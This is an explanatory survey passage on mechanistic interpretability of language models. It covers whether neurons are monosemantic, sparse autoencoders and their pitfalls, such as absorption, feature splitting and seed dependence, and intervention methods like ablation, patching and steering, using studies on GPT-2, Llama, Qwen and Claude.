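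Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on dog words, which make up one in a thousand tokens, and fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 on all other tokens. The dog words contribute about 0.10 to the variance and the fluctuations about 0.25, so the explanation "dog words" accounts for only 29% of the variation, even if it predicts the activation on every dog word perfectly. The neuron would fail a test that requires an explanation to account for half. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would see only dog words and conclude that it stands for one thing. OpenAI added strongly activating passages to its test, which narrows the gap between the two methods.

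Some of the difference also reflects better explanations of the same neurons, because GPT-4 wrote the explanations in 2023, whereas Cammarata worked with current AI tools. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the criterion, someone would have to apply the 2023 criterion with the new tools or the new criterion with the old ones. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who admires the work, also denies that there was an "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%.

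### How much can one job include?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

The objection has force because some description will fit almost any collection of things. A neuron that responded to spaniels, fur coats and velvet cushions could be described as a "soft things" neuron. We can test that description by checking whether the neuron also responds to other soft things, such as moss, and ignores hairless dogs.

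Cammarata grants that the percentages depend on where one sets such thresholds, and most of all on how one counts weak activations. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and whether these count as the same meaning is a matter of choice. He cares more about why different things activate the same neuron, and suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as a single neuron with grouped meanings.

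This supports the claim that the grouping isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda. A researcher who uses a neuron to detect "do it yourself" will get false positives from "iy" even if the connection between them is sensible.

Some of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses turn out to be related on closer inspection. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated text, it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The researchers' tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding words. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses and translated Bengali also involved "pr".

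Other methods give higher counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break each neuron's behaviour into small testable conditions and then groups similar ones. One version of the method found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, because a neuron with one main function and four offshoots could produce the same count. But it shows how much the count depends on where a method draws the boundaries between groups.

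### Predicting a neuron from its description

A better way to check a loose description is to test whether it predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They had AI agents study neurons and write descriptions of them.

Given a description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. An overly broad description could pass it, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

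The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that they could have undone. The "animals" description would do worse on this test, because it would lead to simulated activations at every mention of a cat or cow.

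Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by grouping its activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had already proposed separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons by the circuits involved. Most neurons in the Qwen model had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "tornado". Even after the modes are identified, whether these two are related is debatable, because Colorado has tornadoes and the two words end in the same letters.

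Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They base their case on strong activations, which they think matter most. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

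That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in their loss within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has far more neurons in total. A researcher who explained only the strongest few per cent of activations would therefore miss much more of what Gemma uses than of what the Qwen model uses.

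### What a neuron adds to the prediction

The evidence so far has mostly concerned what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs combine computer security with the Bible, but its output has the single effect of making "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

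This is an example, in a real model, of the problem of content discussed earlier. Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether its inputs or its effects determine what it represents.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Someone who knows the context can therefore usually say which concept the neuron is contributing. But the same neuron could add "dog" in one text and "mortgage" in another, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic.

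Even a neuron with a single function may perform only part of it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that together favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. Keeping these six and four neurons that are always active, while removing all the others in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. These few neurons account for nearly all of those layers' contribution to the prediction after "an", but none of them carries the feature alone. Facts are often spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented related concepts.

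Nanda also worries about such combinations. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but dangerous when a neuron for socks is also active, so labelling every neuron wouldn't guarantee a complete picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%, because naming what a part does is much less than explaining how all the parts produce an answer. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours can be doing.

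Even if each neuron stood for exactly one thing, the residual stream would still have superposition. A layer typically has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons add to it would have to overlap. A researcher who saw only the sum of these vectors would still have to work out which features it contained.

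## Sparse autoencoders: finding features without a list

Probes can show which features a model has added to the residual stream at the word "spaniel", but only for properties we think to train them on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It is a small separate network that learns, from activations alone, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent.

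### How the autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent strengths $f$, and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent, usually with length one. The vector $b_d$ is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and $b_e$ sets how large a reading must be before a latent becomes active. Training lowers the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths:

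$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The pentagon from the toy networks shows why the penalty matters. Take two-dimensional activations and a dictionary of five directions of length one, pointing to the corners for "dog", "recipe", "mortgage", "football" and "poem". A text about a dog has the "dog" direction as its activation. The decoder can reproduce this activation with "dog" at strength 1, or with the two neighbours, "recipe" and "poem", at strength 1.618 each. Both have zero squared error, but the strengths add up to 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so the penalty is smaller for "dog" alone. The encoder gives this answer if its weights are 1.447 times the directions and its biases are −0.447, because its readings are then 1 for "dog" and 0 for the rest, as worked out earlier.

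The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. With only "dog" active, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1-\lambda/2$. A common variant, TopK, avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses in advance how many latents describe each token.

Some methods are more powerful than an autoencoder's encoder at finding a few directions that add up to an activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that these methods could recover features that the language model itself has no way to extract. The encoder carries less of this risk because it works much like one of the model's own feed-forward layers.

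### Labels and scores

Training produces thousands or millions of latents without names. To label them, researchers mostly reuse OpenAI's method for neurons, with a language model writing the labels. A label's score is the correlation between a model's predictions from the label and the latent's real activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, report these results for the first five latents in one dictionary:

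| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The second label is useless for predicting its latent, although it sounds as reasonable as the others.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less compute. In "detection", a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that contain tokens that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the latent.

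As with neurons, a label that is too broad can still score well. If a latent labelled "animals" never responds to dogs, the test will show this only when its sample includes dogs.

### From one layer to Claude

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small Pythia models and found that the autoencoders' latents scored higher than individual coordinates, random directions and the output of older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one.

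Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had first tried to train models in which each neuron would respond to only one kind of thing, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons still mixed unrelated things, because mixing can improve prediction even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and has to predict the next word in texts about dogs, cats, mortgages and poems, which are equally common and each call for a different word. If the neuron responds only to dogs, the network predicts perfectly for a quarter of the texts, and three words are equally likely for the rest, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both dogs and mortgages, two words are equally likely for every text, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69.

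They turned to autoencoders instead and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Even the neuron whose activity most closely matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. One of the researchers also rated how interpretable neurons and latents were, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, and the median latent scored 12, meaning he had a confident and consistent interpretation.

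Bricken and colleagues measured how much a dictionary leaves out by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With 4,096 latents, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the prediction loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

The open question was whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries:

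| Latents in the dictionary | Share inactive on all of 10 million test tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% |

The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Some latents responded to the same concept in different forms. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was the most active latent on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Amplifying it made Claude claim to be the bridge. Another latent responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.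 Such latents are hard to explain by the words in the text alone.

The latents also had better labels than Claude's neurons in tests on 100 random examples of each. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a large model have one main function. But the models differ, and Cammarata's audits give more weight to strong activations and count a neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

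### Common concepts and missing ones

Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out why some concepts get their own latent, the researchers looked at 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a latent was closely related to how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's share of the text was at least about one divided by the number of working latents.

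With 12 million working latents, a concept has to appear at least about once every 12 million tokens to get its own latent. "Dog" easily passes this threshold, but "otterhound" might not. The researchers estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working latents.

The earlier experiments on known data also found that frequency matters, but this result may have a different explanation. Using a latent for something rare does little to reduce an autoencoder's error, even if the language model represents that thing well. The autoencoders were trained on text much like Claude's pretraining text, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the result came from frequency in the autoencoders' training text or in Claude's.

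A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City. Similarly, "otterhound" could be a combination of "hunting dog", "water" and "rare breed".

### How finely to divide a concept

The size of the dictionary also affects what the latents mean. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found three with 4,096 latents and many more with 16,384. In Claude, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting.

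The splits can reveal distinctions that nobody had thought of. Of the three base64 latents, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes into ordinary text. The difference between letters and digits matters because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is not a digit. The "digits" latent accordingly gave much less support to digits as the next token.

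Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal, very large set of features, which a small dictionary summarises. On this view, a latent for "dog" in a small dictionary and latents for "spaniel", "puppy" and "dog at the vet" in a larger one are equally legitimate descriptions at different levels of detail. But researchers then can't use an autoencoder to count a model's features, because the number of latents depends on the dictionary size they chose. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

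Fine divisions also make it harder to say how one latent differs from the next. Ronge and colleagues repeated parts of the Claude work on Llama 3.1, using public autoencoders, and had difficulty telling apart latents on similar themes.

### When the "animal" latent misses dogs

Splitting does little harm if the pieces together cover the whole concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, in which a latent seems to represent a broad concept but unexpectedly fails to activate on some examples of it.

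Let the direction for "animal" be (1, 0) and the direction for what is specific to dogs be (0, 1). A text about an animal that has no latent of its own has the activation (1, 0), and a text about a dog has (1, 1). We would like the autoencoder to describe the dog with both latents, each at strength 1. But it can also give the "dog" latent the direction (0.71, 0.71) and use it alone at strength 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is proportional to 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so training favours the second. The "animal" latent must then be zero for dogs. The encoder can achieve this with the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). Researchers say the "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" feature.

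Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only with another, as "dog" does with "animal", the latent for the narrower feature absorbed the broader one.

Their tests on real models used first letters instead of animals, because no one disputes which letter a word starts with. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most words starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent contained a small "starts with S" component. Because the "short" latent was about five times as active as the "starts with S" latent normally was, it added about as much of that component to the residual stream as the "starts with S" latent normally did.

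When Gemma had to give the first letter of "short", removing the "short" latent greatly weakened its preference for the right letter. When the researchers first removed the latent's "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore used first-letter information carried by a latent that anyone would label "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. No latent identified first letters as well as a linear probe. They didn't check whether "animal" latents miss dogs, but training would reward absorption there too, because every dog is an animal.

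Absorption doesn't remove information from the reconstruction, since the "dog" latent still adds the "animal" direction. But the "animal" label is misleading, because someone who used that latent to search for texts about animals would miss some of the most common ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest that autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy might solve the problem, and that the mismatch between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction could help discover hierarchies.

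### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a seed. If it discovers the features that a model really has, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed, then matched the latents in each pair to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

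By this measure, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87 out of 1.

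These figures look worse than those of Bricken and colleagues, who compared dictionaries for two separately trained transformers. The typical latent in one dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But their comparison used when latents were active, not the latents' directions, and their dictionaries were smaller and trained with the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the penalty agree more across seeds than TopK ones, so seed dependence is partly a matter of design. They also found that larger dictionaries agree less.

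Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and types of autoencoder, the latents that reappeared after retraining with a different random seed carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The latents that did not reappear had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

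They also found that unstable latents can reflect a stable structure. Suppose the model uses a whole plane for some feature. One autoencoder might cover it with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each latent is 60° from the nearest one in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's criterion would count all six as unshared even though both autoencoders found the same plane.

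### Is there one correct dictionary?

Even if the seed problem were solved, the penalty that keeps few latents active would still influence which latents the autoencoder learns. In the earlier example of four animals, the activations were (1, 1) for an adult dog, (1, −1) for a puppy, (−1, 1) for an adult cat and (−1, −1) for a kitten. A dictionary with four latents could contain "dog", "cat", "adult" and "young". Two would then be active at a time, with strengths adding up to 2. Or it could contain one latent for each animal, with only one active at a time, at strength 1.41. The penalty favours the second dictionary, even if every later layer of the model reads species and age separately.

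Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that latents don't give a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They cite Patrick Leask and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning one correct set of basic parts. Some of the evidence comes from training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

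This undermines the hope of listing all of a model's features. Some dictionaries are still better than others, because they reconstruct the activations more accurately or have latents with more predictable effects. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, which fits what Williams and colleagues said about organisms, organs and cells.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

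A model that has learned nothing should score low on a good measure of learned features. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label and score 100 latents from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The labels' scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random embedding.

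Autoencoders trained on a randomised transformer probably score well because the transformer still gives "dog" the same embedding each time, so part of the activation at "dog" is always the same. An autoencoder can devote a latent to that part, and "the word dog" then describes the latent well. Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to "dog", "puppy", "spaniel" and "leash" has an entropy of two bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way, so their latents stayed close to single words.

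Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison between their one-layer model and a version with shuffled weights. In the shuffled version, they found many latents for single words, and others that responded to parts of a context with no pattern they could understand. The trained and shuffled versions were still distinguishable by their scores, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Trained models may therefore have learned features despite the overlap, but a high average score can't show that they do, so Heap and colleagues recommend always including a randomised model for comparison. A latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in six scripts would easily pass that comparison, but one that responds only to the token "dog" would not.

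### Curves in pieces

The sparsity penalty also tends to make autoencoders break curves into pieces. On the earlier circle of days, Tuesday was at (0.62, 0.78). Two latents along the axes could reproduce it with strengths that add up to 1.40, but a latent that points at Tuesday needs only a strength of 1. The penalty is therefore lower with a separate latent for each day, and separate latents hide the order of the days, as the seven probes did. On a smooth curve, such as the one for historical years, a larger dictionary can always divide the curve into smaller pieces, which may account for some feature splitting.

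In a real example from Goodfire, the autoencoder used 23 latents to represent a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". The latents' automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history, parties in legal opinions, and the sides of triangles. None mentioned rhyme or word endings, so anyone who read the dictionary entry by entry would miss what the latents have in common.

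The labels may be accurate for individual latents, but it is a mistake to assume that each latent is a complete feature. Goodfire still considers autoencoders valuable for breaking a model down without a list of features, and reports that one can reconstruct such curves from groups of latents. Doing so requires looking for groups, whereas the usual labelling method treats each latent separately.

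### What a latent is evidence of

Suppose a dictionary contains a latent labelled "has fur", and the label has a high score. This is good evidence that the latent's activation correlates with mentions of furry things in the text the researchers sampled. Before concluding that the model represents fur, they should check that the latent responds to "spaniel", "otter" and a description of a bear's coat, and not just to a few words that a randomised model would also distinguish. They should also test it on their own list of furry animals, because examples chosen for activating the latent can't reveal the furry animals it misses.

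If autoencoders with other seeds find the same direction, or at least the same plane, the result is less likely to be an accident of training. A missing latent is much weaker evidence about what the model represents. The autoencoder may split fur across several latents, include it in latents for particular animals, or omit it because it appears too rarely for a dictionary of that size.

A latent that passes these tests is a strong candidate for the feature "has fur", but the working definition also requires later steps of the computation to use it. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent's effect on the output is an independent check, because an autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them. Their Arabic latent passed this check, since removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

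## Interventions: does the model use the feature?

Removing a latent, as in the Arabic example, tests whether the model uses the information the latent carries, which reading the activation alone can't do. Take the earlier activation for "dog", (2, 1.5, 1), whose entries are the strengths of "animal", "furry" and "barks". Suppose the score for "barked" is the activation's dot product with (0.5, 0, 2), and the score for "shed" is its dot product with (0, 2, 0). Both scores are 3. If we set "furry" to zero, the score for "shed" drops to 0 but the score for "barked" is still 3. A probe can read "furry" from the original activation, but only the score for "shed" depends on it.

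Information can also be present without any use at all, as word identity is in a randomised transformer.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from the computation and leaves the rest alone. To ablate a direction $v$ of length one, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

This turns the dog's activation into (2, 0, 1) if $v$ is the "furry" direction. Researchers can also ablate a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer by setting its output to zero. If the prediction gets worse, the model was probably using something they removed. If nothing changes, the model may not need the property for that prediction, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. Zero can also be an abnormal value for an activation that normally stays between 3 and 5, so setting it to zero may cause damage that has little to do with the property.

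Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers could run the model on a sentence about a dog and on the same sentence about a snake, then replace the dog's activation with the snake's. If the model now predicts "scales" instead of "fur", the copied activation contains something that affects which word the model predicts. The copied activation is also one the model really produces. But a dog differs from a snake in many ways, so copying the whole activation doesn't isolate the feature for fur.

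Steering adds a chosen direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If adding a direction to the model's activations makes it describe a snake as furry, the direction is enough to produce that effect. The model may still use a different mechanism when nobody intervenes, just as turning a clock's hands changes the time it shows without revealing what normally moves them.

### How a name gathers its properties

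Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used ablation to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they took about 1,200 unfinished sentences that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple"). They separated the subject of each sentence ("Beats Music") from the other words, which express the relation.

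Only attention moves information between positions, so researchers blocked it selectively. Suppose a head at the last position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words. Softmax computes these weights from a score for each word. Setting the first word's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the last position gets nothing from that word through that head. The other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

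Geva and colleagues blocked attention in every head across several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could already have reached the last position in the layer before. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

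The researchers applied the model's output step to the vector at the subject's position to see what it contained by then. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "armor", and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers. For the average of the subject's embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of these associations.

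"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured how much information about a subject, such as a person or place, a model has gathered at the subject's position. It converted the model's internal representation there into a ranking of tokens and calculated the share of top-ranked tokens that were related to the subject. Most of these related tokens came from the early feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, cancelling what ten consecutive early feed-forward layers added at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

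Later attention layers then pick out the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose highest-scoring token was the model's final answer. With the subject blocked, the figure fell to 30.2%. The answer's average rank in the subject's list was about 1,000, so attention wasn't simply copying the top token. Attention evidently relies on the enriched subject vectors, because when the researchers patched the subject's vectors from early layers into later attention layers, the answer emerged up to 50% less often.

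The prompt "A dog's body is covered in" can illustrate the idea, although the study used names. The model computes the vector at "dog" without access to the words that follow, so the vector can't depend on which property will complete the sentence. On this account, early layers add "fur", "pet", "bark" and many other associations at that position. Information from the rest of the prompt reaches the last position, where later heads use it to extract "fur" from the vector at "dog".

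The output step translates vectors from the middle of the model only roughly, especially those from early layers. A token's appearance in a Wikipedia article is also only loose evidence that it names a property of the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The roles of feed-forward layers and attention also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

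### From Dallas to Austin

Geva and colleagues blocked positions and layers without targeting a particular concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed single concepts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out "Texas" first or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

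The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million latents, to imitate what the feed-forward layers compute. From its latents they drew a diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Because the imitation is imperfect, they treated the diagram as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself.

Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but had little effect on the latents for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made Claude give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" latents, which they had found with the same sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

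A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, although Lindsey and colleagues think such a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. To suppress "Texas", they set latents to a negative multiple of their normal strength, so a latent at 1.5 might go to −1.5 instead of the 0 that an ablation would give. The effect may therefore be larger than that of removing "Texas". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

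The researchers chose their labels before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they also chose which cases to publish. They say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The position of an intervention can matter as much as its direction. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", latents for that word were already active at the line break before the second line. Steering these latents changed the final word only when it was done at the line break, so a researcher who steered at any other position would have concluded that they had no effect on the final word.

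### Concepts the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran such swaps on a larger scale in newer Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction that, on average over 1,000 texts, most increases the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. They got these directions from Jacobians, as Hernandez and colleagues did for relations, but they averaged the Jacobians over all kinds of context.

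To swap two concepts, researchers measured an activation's strength along each concept's direction and exchanged the two values. For example, suppose an activation had strength 2 along "dog", 0.5 along "cat" and 1 along everything else, with all three perpendicular. The swap would change "dog" to 0.5 and "cat" to 2, and leave the rest at 1.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

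Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The most informative results came from tasks in which a readable concept had no effect. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question:

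| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| name the passage's language | French instead of Spanish |
| name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| continue the passage | still fluent Spanish |
| detect a switch to French within the passage | still detects it |

Over eight passages, the word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all four tasks. The model needs some representation of Spanish to write it, so "text in Spanish" is a feature in every task. But the direction for the word "Spanish" carries that feature only when the model has to name the language or reason about it. An intervention that has no effect can therefore rule out one direction as the carrier of a feature in one task without ruling out the feature itself.

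Gurnee and colleagues also compared these directions with ordinary probes for the unstated step. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of a typical probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had little influence on the answer. The comparison somewhat favours the word directions, because the researchers defined them by their effects on output, and it covers only concepts that one token can name.

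### Steering and its scores

The best-known steering demonstration is the 2024 one in which Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, with the bridge latent held well above its normal maximum. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure. Let $x$ be an activation and $\hat x$ its reconstruction by the autoencoder. The researcher sets one latent to the chosen strength, computes a new reconstruction $\hat x_{\text{new}}$, and adds back whatever the autoencoder missed:

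$$x' = \hat x_{\text{new}} + (x-\hat x)$$

The only change is therefore along the latent's direction. The result shows that the latent has a strong effect related to its label. But texts about the bridge don't normally make Claude say it is a bridge, so pushing the latent to an extreme can cause behaviour that it doesn't cause at its usual strength.

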